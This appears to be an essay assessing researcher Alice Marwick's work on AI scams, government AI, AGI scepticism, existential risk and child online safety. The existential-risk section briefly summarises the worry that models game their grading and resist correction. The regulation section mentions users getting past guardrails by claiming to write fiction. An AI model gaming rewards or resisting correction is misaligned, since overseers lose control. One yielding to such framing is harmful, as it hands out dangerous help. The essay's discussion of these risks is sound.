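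They take the fight against email spam as their model of success, because better filters, legislation and more experienced users reduced spam to a nuisance. A scam is harder to filter than spam because it may start in an advert, continue in a private chat and end at a bank.

### Who should pay

Marwick returned to the legal question in *Deepfake Financial Fraud: The Global Regulation of AI-Driven Scams*, a March 2026 policy brief she wrote with Anya Schiffrin and five others. Schiffrin, who teaches technology policy at Columbia University, had started the project with her students after Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, told her that Taiwan had made platforms liable for some deepfakes. Marwick joined when it was well under way.

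*Deepfake financial fraud*, a summary on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website, says the brief compares about fifteen jurisdictions, including Britain, the EU, the United States, China, Taiwan, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Schiffrin and Marwick conclude that regulators rely too much on individual vigilance and should hold institutions accountable.

Schiffrin and the economist Joseph Stiglitz set out the legal reasoning in The Point's *Why Meta should shoulder the burden of stopping deep fake adverts* (2026). They start from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 argument that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A victim sees one advert designed to deceive, while Meta receives the complaints, can watch how advertisers behave and controls what appears. They cite Reuters reporting that Meta shows more than 15 billion "high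 risk" adverts a day and earns over $7 billion a year from them.

Platforms reply that they handle too many adverts to check. Schiffrin and Stiglitz answer that platforms' profits grow with the number of adverts, so they can afford the checks. This doesn't address accuracy, because a platform that has to pay for every scam it misses may start rejecting honest advertisers who look unusual, much as banks' fraud checks inconvenience honest customers. The brief proposes that platforms verify who their advertisers are, as banks must verify customers. Marwick told Justin Hendrix in *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026) that she didn't think anyone had seriously put such a rule into practice for social platforms.

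Britain has gone furthest in making banks compensate fraud victims. According to National Law Review, since October 2024 eligible victims of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which customers make the transfer themselves, have been able to claim up to £85,000 from their bank or payment provider. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. Customers who expect a refund may take less care, which the rule partly addresses by letting banks refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. Banks may also recover the cost from other customers through higher charges. New Zealand compensates victims only if the bank broke its own anti-scam commitments, which is easier on banks but leaves some blameless victims with nothing.

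Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, gives banks and telecom companies specific duties, such as sending alerts and blocking suspicious texts. If the bank failed in its duties, it bears the loss. If only the telecom company failed, it pays, and if both complied, the customer does. As introduced, the scheme covered phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their login details and then take their money. It left out investment and romance scams in which victims send the money themselves, so it would not have helped Darryl.

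Giglietto's website lists both schemes among the brief's promising models, yet neither makes Meta pay. They support the principle that companies should share the loss, but they can't show whether making platforms liable would reduce fraud. Refunds also come only after the loss, while Marwick wants to stop victims and scammers from meeting. She thinks cutting those contacts by 30 or 50 per cent could have an enormous effect on losses.

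Measures aimed at earlier stages have had mixed results. Many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, but according to the website's summary this has not reliably reduced scams, and in Kenya and Tanzania people buy cards through third parties. In March 2026 Meta announced that it had disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam networks in Southeast Asia, in an operation that led to 21 arrests. Hendrix doubted that this would make much difference to an industry of that size.

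Marwick also favours "friction", small delays that give people time to think. Some shops put up signs telling customers not to buy gift cards for strangers, and she had heard of a checkout clerk who gave the same warning in person. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues likewise argue that the main task is to gain time before money moves. Marwick worries that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will remove such human checks and let criminals work around the clock. She said, however, that she would have no problem with AI replacing the trafficked workers in scam compounds.

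### The statement to Congress

Two weeks after *ScamGPT* appeared, Marwick turned from criminals' use of AI to the government's. On 5 June 2025 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing on AI in the federal government. Marwick did not testify, but she and Brian Chen, the institute's policy director, sent the committee a written submission, *Data and Society Statement for the Record* (Marwick and Chen, 2025).

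Much of the statement concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created and Elon Musk led. Marwick and Chen argue first that DOGE's access to government data broke federal law and threatened everyone's privacy. Agencies hold tax returns, medical records and student loan files separately, and people answer honestly partly because they trust that one agency won't pass their answers to another. This reasoning is close to Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which Marwick had used in her work on teenagers. Marwick and Chen cite press reports that DOGE was building a cross-agency database, and fourteen lawsuits alleging privacy violations.

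In the statement, Marwick and Chen sometimes treat allegations from lawsuits as settled. They write that the Privacy Act of 1974 expressly prohibits combining data that different agencies collected for different purposes. But they also quote a description of how agencies may lawfully share data if they have legislative permission, public notice and written agreements. Their argument that DOGE skipped those steps is stronger.

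Their second claim is that untested AI will damage public services. A Michigan system wrongly flagged people for unemployment fraud, and New York City's chatbot advised businesses to break the law. Indiana signed a $1 billion contract to automate benefit applications and cancelled it in 2009. By then, according to the statement, more than a million residents had wrongly lost or been denied food stamps, Medicaid or cash benefits. These cases show what happens when a government automates decisions and makes errors hard to challenge. The Indiana system long predates generative AI, though, so it is weak evidence of how accurate newer systems are. Marwick and Chen also assert that machines cannot replicate human expertise. That is a sweeping claim about a fast-changing technology, and their case for testing and a right of appeal doesn't depend on it.

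The third claim is about the rules for government procurement. Marwick and Chen praise the Trump administration's April 2025 guidance, which requires agencies to assess the effects of a high-impact AI system before using it. They ask Congress to make sure agencies comply. As a warning, they describe a General Services Administration chatbot that went from 150 users to 1,500 within a month and then to 13,000 in a single day, amid complaints about its data security and usefulness.

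At the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, quoted the same guidance's instruction to remove barriers to AI. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony*, argued that the government was adopting AI too slowly. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, about 80 per cent of it on running old systems. He cited a British trial in which AI tools saved civil servants two weeks a year, and an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could be worth up to $532 billion a year to the US government by 2028. He also wanted Congress to override some state AI laws, which he said would raise costs.

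The two sides were largely describing different uses of AI. Using it to save officials time on paperwork is much less risky than using it to decide who gets food stamps, and the British trial is good evidence only for the paperwork use. Accenture sells technology services to governments, so its estimate deserves some caution. But Marwick and Chen barely addressed Thierer's valid point that leaving old systems in place also costs money and serves the public badly.

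The day after the hearing, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. It did not decide whether the access was legal. Thierer's side lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Chen and a colleague at Data and Society had argued against such a moratorium, according to the organization's *Our Year in Review* (2025).

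### Young people and fraud

Marwick is now studying why young people are vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. *ScamGPT* cited a study by the identity-checking company Social Catfish, which reported that the money children and teenagers lost to scams rose by nearly 2,500 per cent between 2017 and 2022. Generative AI can explain little of that rise, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

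Work is one likely source of risk. Another of the primer's invented victims, Ryan, a 23-year-old graduate, gets a remote job, supposedly from a well-known consulting firm, and a cheque for $3,500 to buy a laptop. His new employer asks him to wire back what he doesn't spend. Then the bank tells him the cheque is counterfeit. FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve website, cites a 2024 Better Business Bureau report that found people aged 18 to 24 more susceptible to fake-cheque scams than any other age group, and suggests that unfamiliarity with cheques may be one reason.

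Figures like these come from people who report a loss, and many victims are too ashamed to do so. Researchers could reach some of these victims through interviews, the method Marwick used with teenagers while at Microsoft, and learn what made an offer believable. They could also learn how young people recognize and avoid scams, which loss reports don't cover.

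## What she has said about AI, AGI and existential risk

Marwick gave her fullest public account of AI in *AI is Not Inevitable with Alice Marwick*, an episode of the Purdue University podcast CAPTivated. Purdue's Center for American Political History, Media, and Technology released the episode on 5 March 2026, but she seems to have recorded it about three months earlier. She says in it that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI bill of rights "last week", and *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Florida Governor's Press Office, 2025) dates that proposal to 4 December 2025. She was also due to lecture at the Purdue centre on 8 December. Her remarks about what AI can do are therefore a year old.

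### Ownership and choice

Marwick thinks the trouble with AI is its "political economy", meaning who owns it, who pays for it and whose interests it serves. A competitive model needs data centres, a huge amount of training data and specialists whose salaries can start at $800,000. During the dot-com boom anyone with a website could start a business, but only a few companies can afford to build AI. She names Microsoft and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and X. In her view the Trump administration supports them in order to beat China and secure American economic dominance.

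She is right about the cost. But she leaves out the Chinese developers, some of whom release models that anyone may download and run, so control is less concentrated than she suggests. Her evidence of political influence is American pressure on the European Union to weaken its data protection and AI laws, and the administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Both show a government siding with the industry, but not that "billionaires are writing policy".

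Her second complaint is that people have little choice about using AI. App makers switch on AI features by default. A friend's boss told everyone in the company to use AI without saying what for, and university administrators want students to be "AI literate" while teachers watch students' writing get worse. Marwick suspects that companies insist on AI because they have spent so much on it and need the investment to pay off.

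These anecdotes can't support her claim that most people's use of AI is not voluntary, and research at her own institute complicates it. Data and Society is studying people who talk to general-purpose chatbots about their personal problems. In the early findings, many do so by choice, at three in the morning, when they have nobody to call or can't afford a therapist. Some tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a therapist. Marwick worries that teenagers will come to depend on chatbots, and that users mistake "private vibes" for privacy. A therapist isn't allowed to sell what a patient says, but a chatbot user can't tell whether an engineer will read the conversation or whether it will be used as training data.

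Marwick's third claim is that none of this is inevitable. She says more technologies fail than succeed, and people can still refuse this one. In 10 or 15 years they may not be able to, just as it became hard to live without a mobile phone once payphones disappeared. She wants people to act locally, for example by asking a school board not to sign a contract with an AI company until the teachers' union has given its opinion.

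She also says that AI is unpopular, and surveys of Americans have repeatedly found more people worried than excited about its growing use in daily life. People who worry about AI may still use it every day. Dash (2026), in *talking through the tech reckoning*, also rejects the idea that AI is inevitable, but doubts that trying to stop ordinary people from using language models will work. He would rather have many small, independent models built for particular purposes. Marwick's case is strongest for decisions that a school, employer or legislature can make. She separately predicts that an AI bubble will probably burst, but a crash in share prices wouldn't make the models disappear.

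### The AGI "fantasy"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Marwick calls it a "fantasy" that AI's creators promoted, and defines it as "some sort of sentient intellect that can solve enormous problems". Her definition combines ability with sentience, the capacity to feel or experience anything, but the evidence about AI's ability is very different from the evidence about its sentience.

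In December 2025 she said she saw no evidence that developers were approaching "an actual artificial intelligence", because "All large language models do is predict the next word in a sentence." This is a roughly accurate description of the output. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. But that puts no obvious limit on what the text can contain. A model writing one word at a time can work through a problem, detect a mistake and try another approach. By 2025 developers were also rewarding models for correct answers, which trains them to do more than imitate what people have written.

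In July 2025, five months before the interview, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. That met the gold-medal standard. The contest requires complete written proofs, so text that merely sounds right earns little credit.

Marwick's view of what AI can do is out of date. She told listeners that language models were good for routine emails, editing and finding the right word, and that she would never use them for research. Her warning about invented facts is still sensible, but models can now do far more than she listed. She may be right that no existing system is sentient, but a system can prove theorems or do somebody's job without being sentient.

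The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument about marketing in *Artificial Intelligence*. She traces the term to a 1956 summer project whose organisers needed a label that would attract funding. People have since applied it to chess programs, protein prediction, transcription and chatbots, and she argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. That is a good reason to distrust claims about "AI" in general, but it has no bearing on whether a particular system has proved a particular theorem.

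### Silicon Valley's beliefs

Marwick traces the belief in AGI to a culture she knows from her fieldwork in San Francisco. She says people in technology mostly socialise with each other and find it hard to think about problems other than their own. They believe that the very rich deserve their wealth, which she calls an "almost eugenics-level belief" in the superiority of tech workers. They also love science fiction and hope that people will one day upload their minds to a computer. She finds these ideas close to religious and recommends the philosopher Émile Torres on them. The ideas are also convenient for technology executives, because if AGI will end poverty and cure cancer, the work that makes them rich is also the best thing they can do for humanity.

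That last point is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says its product will solve poverty. But people can believe something for bad reasons and still be right, so explaining where the belief came from can't show that AGI is impossible. Marwick's fieldwork also covered the social media business and ended in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded and eleven before Anthropic was. Fernandez had already complained that *Status Update* contained little about how engineers saw their own work, and that gap matters here because she is describing what engineers and researchers believe about AGI. She offered no evidence in the interview for the remark about eugenics.

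### Existential risk and AI ethics

Marwick described a "schism" among people who study the effects of AI. One group worries about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. She compared their fear to Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. The other group works on AI ethics or AI justice, and she clearly sympathizes with them.

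She connected the first group with some effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and with the rationalists, an overlapping community devoted to clearer reasoning. She said both like to think through difficult intellectual problems in "bloodless, disconnected ways", far from how people actually live. She added that the two sides can agree on some things, but did not say which.

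Marwick also thought that people were warning of extinction much less than they had a few years before. This was doubtful even then, since two months earlier Nate Soares, one of the best-known advocates of the extinction argument, had made it on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Her view was plainly wrong by the following spring, when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's "existential threat". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, had also kept warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

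The split has also lasted. Bender and her co-host, the sociologist Alex Hanna, attacked Sanders's panel on their podcast in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). In September Hanna discussed concentrated power, hidden labour and environmental harm in CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026).

People who work on existential risk reply to the comparison with Skynet that their argument doesn't need a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. Soares says AI systems are "grown" rather than "crafted", because developers run a training process but don't choose the drives that come out of it. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring and produced a species that invented contraception. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, similarly worries that models may learn to game the grading, because training rewards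 them for high scores rather than for actually helping people. If such a system became capable enough, it might resist correction simply because correction would get in its way.

Whether this will happen is disputed, but Marwick dismissed it because nothing close to such a system was in sight, and the Olympiad results had already weakened that reason. Her point about money doesn't fit this group well either, because people who want founders to stop building AGI don't gain, as founders do, from the belief that it is near. "Bloodless" may be a fair description of how some rationalists write, and Marwick can reasonably say that a person wrongly denied food stamps needs help now, but neither point is evidence about how likely a takeover is.

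Two later documents are relevant to whether she has changed her mind, but neither is conclusive. She is a co-author of a 2026 paper on universities, Beard, Roehrick and colleagues' *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*. It lists 14 neglected issues, drawn from the suggestions of 27 experts, including that students should learn to help society reduce existential risk, including from AI. But according to the paper, individual authors may not endorse all of it, and its workshops took place in September 2025, before the podcast. Marwick submitted issues and attended a workshop, but the table of participants doesn't list her as completing the final scoring.

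The other document is a reading list that Marwick prepared for a talk on AI and democracy. It is undated but includes work from 2026. Her headings include "Technofascism", "Automated Austerity" and "Alternate Models of AI". Power was evidently still her main subject, although the last of these headings shows that she doesn't reject AI outright.

Most of her argument does not depend on the claim about AGI. Without that claim, the case against concentrated ownership gets stronger, because it matters more who controls a system that can do research than who controls one that drafts emails. People can object to compulsory AI at work however good the AI is. *Field Theory* (2026), an essay on AI and social science in the journal *Daedalus*, shows that the two positions are compatible, because it accepts that AI may transform or upend social research and still makes the distribution of opportunity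 and risk a central question.

This also suggests that the two sides might find some agreement, since neither trusts a few companies to restrain themselves. Beard and colleagues list damage to democratic institutions among the ways AI could add to existential risk, and Marwick has studied that kind of damage since 2016.

### How she would regulate AI

Marwick thinks AI is more like a car than a toaster and will need rules for the models, for how people use them and for their effects on workers. She borrows the car comparison from *Danger Sound Klaxon!*, Matthew Jordan's history of the car horn. When the first cars appeared, roads were full of people, horses and goats. Drivers bought the klaxon because it was the loudest horn, audible about 300 feet away, which gave everyone time to get clear. Safe driving eventually required a system of rules and other inventions.

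She doesn't think the companies' own safeguards are enough. An engineer pointed out to her that a guardrail on a motorway is a physical barrier, while an AI "guardrail" only instructs the model to withhold something it could output. If a model refuses to give advice on murder, the user can claim to be writing a story. This slightly understates the safeguards, since companies also train models to refuse and run separate filters, and her claim that a skilled user will "always" get through is too strong. Her argument is stronger for openly released models, because anyone who has a copy can try to remove its safeguards, and some developers believe there should be none. "This technology can be so incredibly dangerous," she said, depending on who uses it and for what, which is close to what people on the other side of the schism say about misuse.

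Marwick wants laws built on principles that will outlast any one technology. American privacy law is, as she complains, a patchwork. She says it protects video rental records but not email, though a 1986 federal law gives email some protection. She would limit how long anyone may keep data and forbid using it for any purpose other than the original one. She would also bar the government from buying data from brokers or hiring a company such as Palantir to combine records from different agencies, a practice she had also opposed in her statement to Congress. She wants stronger union rights to give workers a say over any new tool, whether a camera or a chatbot. At *Politico*, the journalists' contract required discussion before the company introduced AI. The company launched two AI products without any discussion, and the union successfully challenged them.

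A rule against reusing data would cover what people tell chatbots, even if it didn't mention chatbots. But principles leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, and privacy and worker dignity provide little guidance on a model that helps someone make a weapon. Marwick's own examples also point towards specific rules. The klaxon was a response to cars, and she praised an Illinois law that banned mental health chatbots. She also liked some, but not all, of the Florida plan. According to Martinez, in *Mind the Gap*, the resulting bill would regulate AI platforms, require them to be open with users and let people seek remedies in court.

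### Child safety and age checks

Marwick thinks the US government employs people who could write good technology law, for instance at the Federal Trade Commission, but lacks the political will except during a moral panic, "when the worst legislation is passed". Her example is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she had criticised before she joined Data and Society. *Child Online Safety Legislation (COSL)* (Marwick, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such bills and the evidence for them.

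Marwick and her colleagues accept that the child online safety bills are well meant but expect them to do little for teenagers' mental health, which depends on much more than social media. A platform has to identify children to treat them differently, so users must hand over more personal data and may lose their anonymity. Vulnerable teenagers could lose access to information and to people like themselves, particularly where a law gives parents more control. Gancelo, in *Child Online Safety Legislation*, also quotes Marwick as saying that the government shouldn't decide whether content is harmful. Marwick and her colleagues would prefer a general privacy law, limits on advertising, better mental health care, and places where young people can meet without adults.

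On 29 June 2026, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House had passed a package of child-safety bills and that a competing Senate measure stood in its way. Stanciuc (2026) gives the vote as 267 to 117 in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The House removed the "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, which senators consider essential. Campbell (2026) reported in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* that a Senate committee approved its own version in August. Civil liberties groups still object, and McKinney (2026) argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* that the House package would control Americans' browsing and private messages.

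Supporters of these laws begin with the deaths of children. When DeSantis presented his AI plan, he told the story of a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*. Parks and libraries are welcome, but they won't stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager. Supporters can argue that parents can't supervise every conversation, that companies have had years to act, and that society already accepts age checks for alcohol and gambling. They can show that some products are dangerous for some children without proving that social media caused the general decline in teenagers' mental health.

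Much depends on how the age checks would work. Diktas, Howery and Caplan (2025), in *The Future (and Past) of Child Online Safety Legislation*, pointed out that lawmakers were relying on verification methods nobody had settled on. In *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge proposes a middle position in which the checks depend on how risky a service is. A pornography site might then have to verify ages while a health information site would not. This would answer part of Marwick's objection, though somebody would still have to decide which services are risky.

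The software industry has found her work useful too. Its trade association, SIIA, summarised the 2024 primer for policymakers in *Understanding Child Online Safety Proposals*. The primer's authors wanted stricter regulation of technology companies, but an industry group can quote their objections to KOSA without endorsing the rest of their argument.

Marwick told the podcast that chatbots should have been safe for young people from the start, and that companies had ignored users' well-being in order to grow. She also complained that people rarely ask children what they want from technology. A privacy law wouldn't make anyone test a chatbot before releasing it. Public Knowledge's *The Kids Aren't Alright Online* (2025) calls for safer products by default, which suggests that a law could require such tests for every user. Such a law would need no age checks and would also protect adults in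 a crisis.
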